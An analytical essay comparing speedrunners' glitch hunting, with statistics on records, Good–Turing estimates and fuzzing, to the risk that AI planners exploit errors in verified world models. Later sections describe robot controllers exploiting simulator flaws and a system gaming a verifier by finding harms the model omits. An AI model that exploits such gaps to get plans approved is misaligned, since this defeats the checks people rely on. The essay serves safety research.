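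To test the formula, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and predicted the 1,481 improvements that followed. The average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for a forecast of no improvement. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, the advantage was much smaller, 3.20 against 3.33, because every method failed to predict the few very large improvements. New glitches presumably caused some of these, but the data don't include the cause of each improvement.

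The formula could also show whether times are approaching a limit. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their total is finite, and the record never falls below some positive time. If β is −1 or higher, the record can fall towards zero under the formula, which is impossible in a real game, so the formula would have to fail eventually. The 95% interval for the average β runs from −1.01 to −0.86, and Erdil and Sevilla conclude that they can't tell which case applies.

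The two fits show how misleading an early estimate can be. With only the first ten records, β is about −1.30 and A is about 0.13. Without the random factor, these values imply that no record time will fall below 64% of the first. With 50 records, the typical values imply no limit.

The data also show that waits between records stay constant or grow slowly, so players must be making many more attempts, improving their skill or discovering better methods. If players made attempts at a constant rate, and every attempt were a random draw from the same range of times, the waits would grow much faster. A record in the top 10% would take about ten attempts to beat, but the new record would typically be in the top 5%, and beating that would take about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that under these assumptions the wait for a new record grows on average by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time. After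 ten records it would be some 22,000 times as long.

### Skill and new glitches in *Super Mario Bros.*

The record history of *Super Mario Bros.* helps to separate better execution from new glitches. In April 2007 the record stood at 5:00.355. Players have since broken it 39 times, lowering it by 6.06 seconds to 4:54.299. Nine of those records used a new glitch, or a new way of performing or placing an old one. These nine took off 2.06 seconds in total, while the other 30 took off 3.99.

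This count understates the glitches' contribution, because a player using a new trick often loses time elsewhere. In October 2016, Kosmic set a record with a new method for the flagpole glitch, in which Mario clips into the block at the base of the pole. The glitch saves about 0.35 seconds each time, but he made a mistake in a later level and beat the old record by only 0.05 seconds. Two days later, another player used the same trick without that mistake and gained a further 0.32 seconds, which the count includes under better execution.

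Tool-assisted runs give a cleaner comparison because they contain few mistakes. The fastest one without glitches takes 5:02.485, and the fastest one with the glitches that human runners may use takes 4:54.265, so the known glitches save about 8.2 seconds. The 2007 record included glitches that saved just over five seconds, so later glitches save about three. By this estimate, new glitches account for about half of the improvement since 2007.

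The last of the nine records dates from September 2023. The eight records since then have cut only 0.33 seconds in total, all through better play in the final level. During the same period, players found the code execution glitch, which doesn't affect the record because nobody can perform it by hand. Record times therefore can't establish that the search for glitches is finished, because they reflect only the glitches that people can use to go faster.

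### Estimating what remains

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, because they want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to one they haven't seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their statistics to software testing. The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. If testers run n independent trials and see f1 bugs exactly once, the chance that the next trial will show a new bug is about

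f1 / n.

The reason is that a trial, had it come last, would have shown something new only if its bug didn't occur in any other trial. If each trial shows at most one bug, that is true of f1 of the n trials.

In an invented example, a program plays a level 1,000 times with random inputs, and nothing unusual happens in 960 of the runs. One glitch occurs 20 times, another 11 times and another 4 times, and five glitches occur once each. So f1, the number of glitches seen exactly once, is 5, and the chance that the next run will show a new glitch is about 5/1,000, or one in 200.

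Testers can't tell from this estimate how many glitches are left. It would fit a single glitch with a one in 200 chance of appearing in a run, or 5,000 glitches with a chance of one in a million each. The estimate is also rough for rare events. Its mean squared error is proven to be at most 1/n, where n is the number of runs, so with 1,000 runs the typical error could be about 3 percentage points, six times the estimate.

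If the testers see no glitches, the estimate is zero, but some may still exist. With n independent trials and no finds, one can be 95% confident only that the chance per trial is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 5%. A thousand hours of testing without a find therefore can't rule out, at that confidence level, a glitch that occurs once every 333 hours. If a million people then played the game for ten hours each, they would encounter such a glitch about 30,000 times.

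Testers who have found no errors can still use Good–Turing by counting something else, such as the parts of the program that each run reaches. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate then gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose an error, because exposing an error would count as discovering something new and so can't be more likely than discovering anything new at all. In a game, this works only if a glitch would count as new, so a program that records only positions gets no such limit for glitches that build up speed in place.

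### The rising cost of new bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of bugs found grows with computing effort. They ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They report that doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that finding each additional bug in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines. If each additional bug requires doubling the number of machines, finding ten more requires 1,024 times as many machines.

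This pattern makes sense if bugs differ widely in rarity. Suppose random inputs trigger one bug once in 1,000 trials, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each time the number of trials doubles, testers can then expect to find about one more bug.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the times in their data. For 512 machines, they treated a bug that had taken 512 minutes to find as if it had taken one. This method guarantees that more machines find the same bugs proportionally faster. The exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find new bugs is a real result, because it depends on how quickly discoveries became rarer during the runs. They also assumed that the machines share their findings instantly, so the true number needed would be higher.

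Progress was sometimes uneven. In the network analysis program Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, a library for reading a common file format, coverage suddenly began to rise faster. Böhme and Falk continued that test for three months and found two phases, each with its own steady rate. A search can therefore speed up after slowing down, possibly because it has reached a new part of the program.

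### Why speedrunners don't fit the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same set of possibilities. But speedrunners' trials aren't independent, because they watch each other's videos and test whatever looks promising. One contributor to *Your glitch discoveries* found a glitch in *Super Mario Land* by chance, but learned of one in *EarthBound* from other people's videos and then did "a TON of testing" to make it work reliably. Once somebody posts a useful glitch, hundreds of players repeat it, so it no longer counts towards f1 and the estimate falls, even though nobody has searched anywhere new.

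Nobody knows n either, because Speedrun.com lists completed runs but not the attempts that players abandoned or the sessions in which a glitch hunter found nothing. Players also overlook glitches, as Spider-Waffle at first did in *Half-Life 2*.

Some of the glitches counted in f1, the number seen exactly once, may not be errors in the program. Mario's unexplained teleport in *Super Mario 64* would add 1 to this count, even though a hardware fault may have caused it.

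The set of possibilities also changes when players get a new tool or goal. No estimate based on ordinary speedruns could have included the slow tricks that players found for the A Button Challenge.

Programs that send random inputs from a fixed starting point fit the assumptions much better, but estimates based on them apply only to the kinds of input they use. Programs that use their own discoveries to choose what to try next don't run independent trials either. Böhme and Falk's mathematical model leaves out this feedback, although the two fuzzers they tested use it.

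### People and programs

People and programs tend to miss different things. In *Prince of Persia*, the solver Jaffar found faster movement than any player had, while people found the skips. Jaffar needed more than 800 billion re-records, while the player who used the pause-menu glitch in the Super Nintendo version needed about 62,000. The two versions differ, so these counts aren't directly comparable, but trying the right kind of input mattered more than the number of attempts.

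Programs have an advantage in parts of a game that people can hardly reach, such as the highest levels of *Tetris*. People have done better when a glitch needed an explanation. For example, they linked a rising platform to the way a console rounds numbers, and worked out from a crash in one game that another might have the same fault. Such discoveries can take many people years of unpaid work, which is hard to compare with a bill for computing time.

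Language-model agents might combine both approaches. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues) tests whether such agents can finish games quickly. In one test, the agents played *Pokémon Blue* from screenshots. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames to win the first badge, about four times as long as the human record of 40,435.

In another test, an agent edits a complete list of inputs, the game replays it, and the agent learns the frame in which the run reached the goal. On the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, the researchers gave eleven agents a slow run of 9,498 frames to improve. The best result was 8,412 frames. When the agents started without a run, three never finished the level, but the other eight finished it in only 1,844 to 2,405 frames. Agents given a working run made small changes to it and kept its slow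 route. Jaffar's search had a similar weakness, though in that case people had set the route.

Fujinuma and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* from 2003, and it saved three frames in 200 rounds of editing. They call the 2003 run near-optimal, but it is about 18 seconds slower than Maru's 2019 run, so people had found more than 1,000 frames to save. Merging two other tool-assisted runs worked better, saving 26 frames over the faster one. Agents also did much better when they could replay the game many times between edits. One came close to the human record in the first level of *Super Mario Land* this way. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

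The flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* shows how people and programs can work together. Tool-assisted runs had used it for years, but players thought it was impossible to perform by hand. In 2016 the glitch hunter sockfolder wrote a program to try Mario's possible movements by brute force, and used it to find a method that humans could perform consistently.

### Which searches we hear about

Nearly all of this evidence comes from famous games, although most games have hardly any speedrunners. Erdil and Sevilla chose popular games whose records were repeatedly broken. They required 50 records per category, which excluded any category where progress stopped after ten. They got similar results with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, but kept the same requirement.

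A game's popularity may also affect how well language models speedrun it. Fujinuma and colleagues compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar but little-known open-source game. The best agent improved the time of an existing run by 24.4% in *Pokémon* but only 5.9% in *Tuxemon*. The researchers suspect that the models had learned about *Pokémon* from their training data.

Successful hunts also get more attention than failures. Players post videos when they find a way through a wall, but usually have nothing to show after a month of failed attempts. Without a record of the failures, we can't calculate how often a determined search succeeds. We also can't tell from a short list of glitches whether a game has few errors or has many that remain undiscovered because few people have looked for them.

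However, the bias towards popular games makes it safer to conclude that a few months of testing are unlikely to find every serious error in a game much larger than *Super Mario Bros.* That game is a small program, and few games have had so many skilled people searching them for so long, yet players still found a way to skip to its ending after 40 years.

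## What game glitches can tell us about verified world models

Decades of searching can still miss an error, so some AI researchers want to rely on proof instead. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

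### Proving that a plan is safe

The proposal starts from a world model of the system's surroundings and adds two parts:

- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the system or its plans against the specification and the world model. It produces a proof that they meet the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that they won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees, and they want at least level 8. Fuzzing, the method on their list that most resembles glitch hunting, is at levels 4 and 5. They also rank world models, with a simulator that has learned from data and that nobody can inspect at level 1, and a model that provably simplifies the laws of physics without contradicting them at level 4.

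Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this idea. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that it would be much harder for an AI system to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 statement, Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely now, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann also writes that as computers take over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

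Critics start from the same point. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs with random inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the problem the proposal is meant to solve that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

### Earlier comparisons with speedrunning

Few sources connect world models with speedrunning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) mentions speedrunning in its introduction, alongside mimicry in nature and arbitrage in financial markets, as an example of what can go wrong when an approximation is badly chosen. It cites Scully-Blaker's study of speedrunning but does not discuss games further.

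The forum post *Speedrun ruiner research idea* proposes a program that would monitor any game's memory and block glitches, in the hope that a similar program could stop AI systems from exploiting errors in their training simulators. Both programs would have to distinguish exploiting an error from performing very well. After twenty minutes' thought, the author gave a 25% chance that anyone could build the game tool and a 50% chance that its methods would transfer well to modern AI training. One reply suggests finding where a game stores the player's position and watching for sudden changes. That would catch Mario travelling between parallel universes but would miss the slowly rising platform on the Wii.

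Neither source tests this analogy against data. Its value depends on how closely glitches resemble the errors that would matter in a world model.

### Two kinds of error

A world model can violate its own stated requirements. Suppose one requirement is that no character can pass through a solid wall, but some sequence of inputs takes a character through one. A verifier that covers every case can't prove that the requirement holds, and it will often produce that sequence as a counterexample.

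A world model can also meet the requirement while the real world behaves differently. The proof is valid, but the system can still do harm.

Andrew Dickson gives an example of the limits of such proofs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the program had no internal bugs of certain kinds, but it couldn't guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that every transistor in the computer would work. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

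A game has no outside reality to match, so strictly speaking its glitches can't be of the second kind. But players have often used one program as a model of another, for example by planning a run on an emulator and then trying it on a console. Among the recorded cases, differences between the two are the closest to errors of the second kind.

| Case | Requirement | Result of a proof attempt |
|---|---|---|
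| Mario skips through a wall at 400 units per frame | Mario never gets from one side of a wall to the other | Fails, revealing the glitch |
| *Super Mario Bros.* pushes Mario deeper into a wall | The same | Fails, revealing the glitch |
| Backwards long jump | Running and jumping never take Mario above a set speed in any direction | Fails, revealing the glitch |
| Accelerated hopping in *Half-Life 2* | No jump makes a player who is above the limit faster | Fails, revealing the glitch |
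| Rising platform, with the Nintendo 64 as the model | The platform stays near its starting height | Succeeds, but the platform rises on the Wii |
| Parallel universes, with an emulator as the model | Mario's route doesn't crash the game | Succeeds, but the console usually crashes |
| *The Witness*, with a map of walkable ground as the model | The player can't reach the final challenge while its doors are shut | Succeeds, but the player opens the doors from far away |

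Most of the famous glitches are in the first group, which is a point in favour of proof. A verifier with access to the code and level data of *Super Mario 64* could have reported the backwards long jump before Nintendo released the game, but it is unclear whether anyone could have completed such a proof. Fully verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took a great deal of expert labour, and the reconstructed code of *Super Mario 64* has over 600,000 lines.

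The result also depends on how the requirement is worded. A rule that limits only Mario's forward speed, or only forbids him to overlap a wall, has the same gaps in a proof as in a tester's automatic check. In both cases the model describes the game perfectly, and the mistake is in the specification.

### A car with overrated brakes

Dalrymple and colleagues use self-driving cars as one of their examples but give no braking figures, so the numbers here are invented. A planner controls a car that must never hit a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the brakes reduce the car's speed by 8 metres per second every second, and they act at once. A car that brakes at rate a from speed v needs a distance of

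d = v² / (2a).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this is 400/16 = 25 metres. The verifier therefore proves that the car is safe at that speed whenever it can see 25 metres of clear road.

The proof contains no mistake, but on a wet road the real brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle after 25 metres, still moving at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

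A cautious planner might never expose the error, since a car that always keeps 60 metres clear stops in time on either road. But a planner rewarded for short journeys will drive as fast as the proof allows, which is √(16d) for a clear distance d, so it relies on the wrong figure whenever its view is short. Speedrunners expose errors in a similar way. Mario hardly ever reaches a wall at 400 units per frame in ordinary play, but speedrunners make this happen on purpose.

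One remedy in the proposal is a deliberately vague model. Suppose the model allows any braking rate from 4 to 8 m/s², and the proof has to hold for all of them. With 25 metres of clear road, the car may drive at no more than √(2 × 4 × 25) ≈ 14 metres per second (51 km/h), and on the wet road it stops in 20 metres. On ice, where the rate might be 1.5 m/s², the car would still hit the obstacle at about 40 km/h, because that rate is outside the model's range.

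Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to compare its model with what it observes, and to hand over to a trustworthy backup if the two disagree. But the mismatch in the car's braking would appear only when it braked hard, and by then the backup couldn't stop it either. A monitor would help if something, such as a rain sensor, revealed the problem earlier. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticises the proposal for having no mechanism to deal with gaps in the model. This criticism is too harsh, because ranges and monitors both do that, but neither would save this car on unexpected ice.

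### Robots that exploited their simulators

A program that trains in a simulation can learn to exploit the simulation's errors, which researchers call model exploitation. According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, the phrase became established after a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber on agents that learn inside world models, and a 2019 paper by Janner and others. The problem is older than the phrase. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that controllers optimised in hand-built simulations routinely exploit differences between the simulation and real physics.

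Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, wanted a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained a neural network on 16.5 hours of recordings from the real robot to predict what the robot's camera would see after each movement. They then trained the robot's controller entirely inside this network instead of programming a physics simulator.

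The controller found at least two tricks. In one, the hand moved into the pose for lifting and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer by an "invisible force". Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting controllers on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the network further on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data in all. The final controller lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

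They also had people explore the simulated world with a virtual reality headset and motion sensors, looking for places where it behaved wrongly. Some game studios likewise combine human glitch hunters with a learning program. The learning program had the advantage of finding the errors that the next controller was likely to exploit.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar trick in a test where a robot arm moves a cube. The world model predicted that the cube would attach itself "magically" to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better search can't fix such an error, according to the researchers, so they retrained the world model on the planner's failures. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They say they don't yet know when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again.

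In these cases, a program searching for reward found errors that the ordinary training data had not corrected. None of the cases involved a formal proof about the world model, so they show that learned models contain exploitable errors, but not that a verifier has ever approved a harmful plan because of one.

### Reasons to expect the same trouble

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that exploitable errors are nearly unavoidable. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If J(π) is the average reward that policy π earns in reality, and J′(π) is the reward the model predicts, the model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

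J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

This means the worse policy scores higher in the model. The theorem covers any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy. Unless the choice of policy makes no difference, a model either matches the real ranking of all the policies in the set or reverses at least one pair. This is still true if the search is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

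This explains why there is likely to be something for a strong search to find, but the theorem doesn't show how much harm the wrong choice does. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect small, rare reversals to be harmless in practice, so it matters how errors grow over a long plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a world model is wrong with probability at most p in each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and there are 30 steps per second, that probability is about 90% for an hour. But the error bound p has to hold for the steps the planner chooses. In *Super Mario 64*, a wall that stops Mario in a million ordinary collisions lets him through whenever he moves fast enough to skip past it.

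Bhamidipaty and colleagues also calculate how far ahead a planner can look without making a serious mistake. Let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones. The system earns at most 1 unit of reward per step, and its designers accept reversals of up to ε units. The safe horizon, in steps, is then

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

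With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% raises H to 101 steps, so a model with a hundredth of the error lets the planner look only about nine times as far ahead.

Since δ is a maximum, a large error in one place can ruin the guarantee. Suppose that a model is perfect except that it wrongly predicts one wall to be solid. That error makes δ equal 1, and the safe horizon falls to two steps. The formula doesn't include average accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe.

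The speed caps suggest another concern, because each limited a stand-in for speed. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that measurable stand-ins for ideas such as harm can fail once a system optimises for them. Turning a requirement into mathematics can also change its meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal requirements usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) says of the guaranteed-safety proposal that a formal system can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the translation was faithful.

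Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified computer systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware. Speedrunning rules forbid tampering with the console, but attackers don't have to follow such rules.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Speedrunning suggests a weakness in this argument. Players came to know *Super Mario 64* much better than its developers did, and an AI system could similarly know more about the world than the model that people have written or approved for the verifier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, partly concedes this by limiting its aims to systems that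 can't discover and exploit new physical principles in simulation.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A glitch is useful to a speedrunner because the goal is to beat the game itself. If Mario gets through a wall in the program, nothing outside the program can change that. But a plan that relies on an error in a world model may fail in the real world. Amigo's robot earned high reward in the simulation for pulling a box without touching it, which no real robot can do. An AI system with a real-world goal therefore has a good reason to avoid relying on such errors when it recognises them.

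This difference is less reassuring if failure is dangerous, as it is for the car. It also disappears if the system is rewarded for getting plans approved. The verifier and its world model are then the game, and the system gets its reward before anyone carries out the plan. A system trying to cause harm would be in a similar position to a speedrunner, because it could look for a harmful effect that the world model leaves out. Its plan would pass the check and still cause the harm in reality.

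Games also had to be cheap and fun, and nobody needed them to be accurate at speeds players weren't supposed to reach. *Super Mario 64* had a thirtieth of a second to compute each frame, while a verifier can spend hours on a plan that takes seconds to carry out. The movement code of *The Witness* shows that careful design can achieve a lot. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for things scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it unsuitable for chatbots. A hand-checked model of a power grid may therefore have far fewer exploitable errors than a game, but there is less reason to expect this of a network trained on 16.5 hours of recordings.

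A world model can also include bounds on how wrong it may be, which game engines lack. The theorem of Bhamidipaty and colleagues applies to a model that makes one set of predictions. If a model instead allows a range of behaviour that always includes what really happens, then anything a verifier proves for the whole range is also true in reality. Such a model can be very imprecise, for example specifying only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees.

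People disagree about whether anyone can build such models for difficult problems without making the range so wide that nothing useful is provable. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that they are feasible "risible". The two sides have argued about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas in 2022 researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Defenders reply that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This rule would be safe, but it would forbid some useful gene therapies.

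The reply makes the problem much smaller but covers only one route into the cell. Dickson also mentions that somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Such a sequence wouldn't need a protein that opens the cell, so it could pass the test. The water over the moat door in *Super Mario 64* had a similar weakness, since it stopped only slow players.

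*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports progress towards learned models whose error researchers can measure. A network's own uncertainty is not yet a reliable guide to its error. Amigo and colleagues had their networks predict the same recordings several times and compared the spread of the predictions with their error. The ratio of spread to error would be 1 if the two were equal. It was 0.665 for the large network and 0.275 for a smaller one, so both were overconfident.

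Developers can also restrict the search, whereas Nintendo couldn't control what players tried once they had bought its cartridges. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes short simulated runs as a common way to keep errors from accumulating. *WoVR* (2026) starts its simulated runs near the decisive moments of a task, because long runs often end in successes that could never happen. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the reward for parts of a run where the world model's predictions look unreliable. In *Super Mario 64*, the equivalent would be to prove that a wall stops Mario at any speed below 400 and then keep him below that speed.

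The defence of the proposal describes a way to apply this idea to a machine in use. An advanced controller operates the machine only as long as a simpler, more cautious one could still bring it back to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. But if the verifier uses the world model to work out which situations the cautious controller can recover from, and the model overrates a car's brakes, the advanced controller will still hand over too late.
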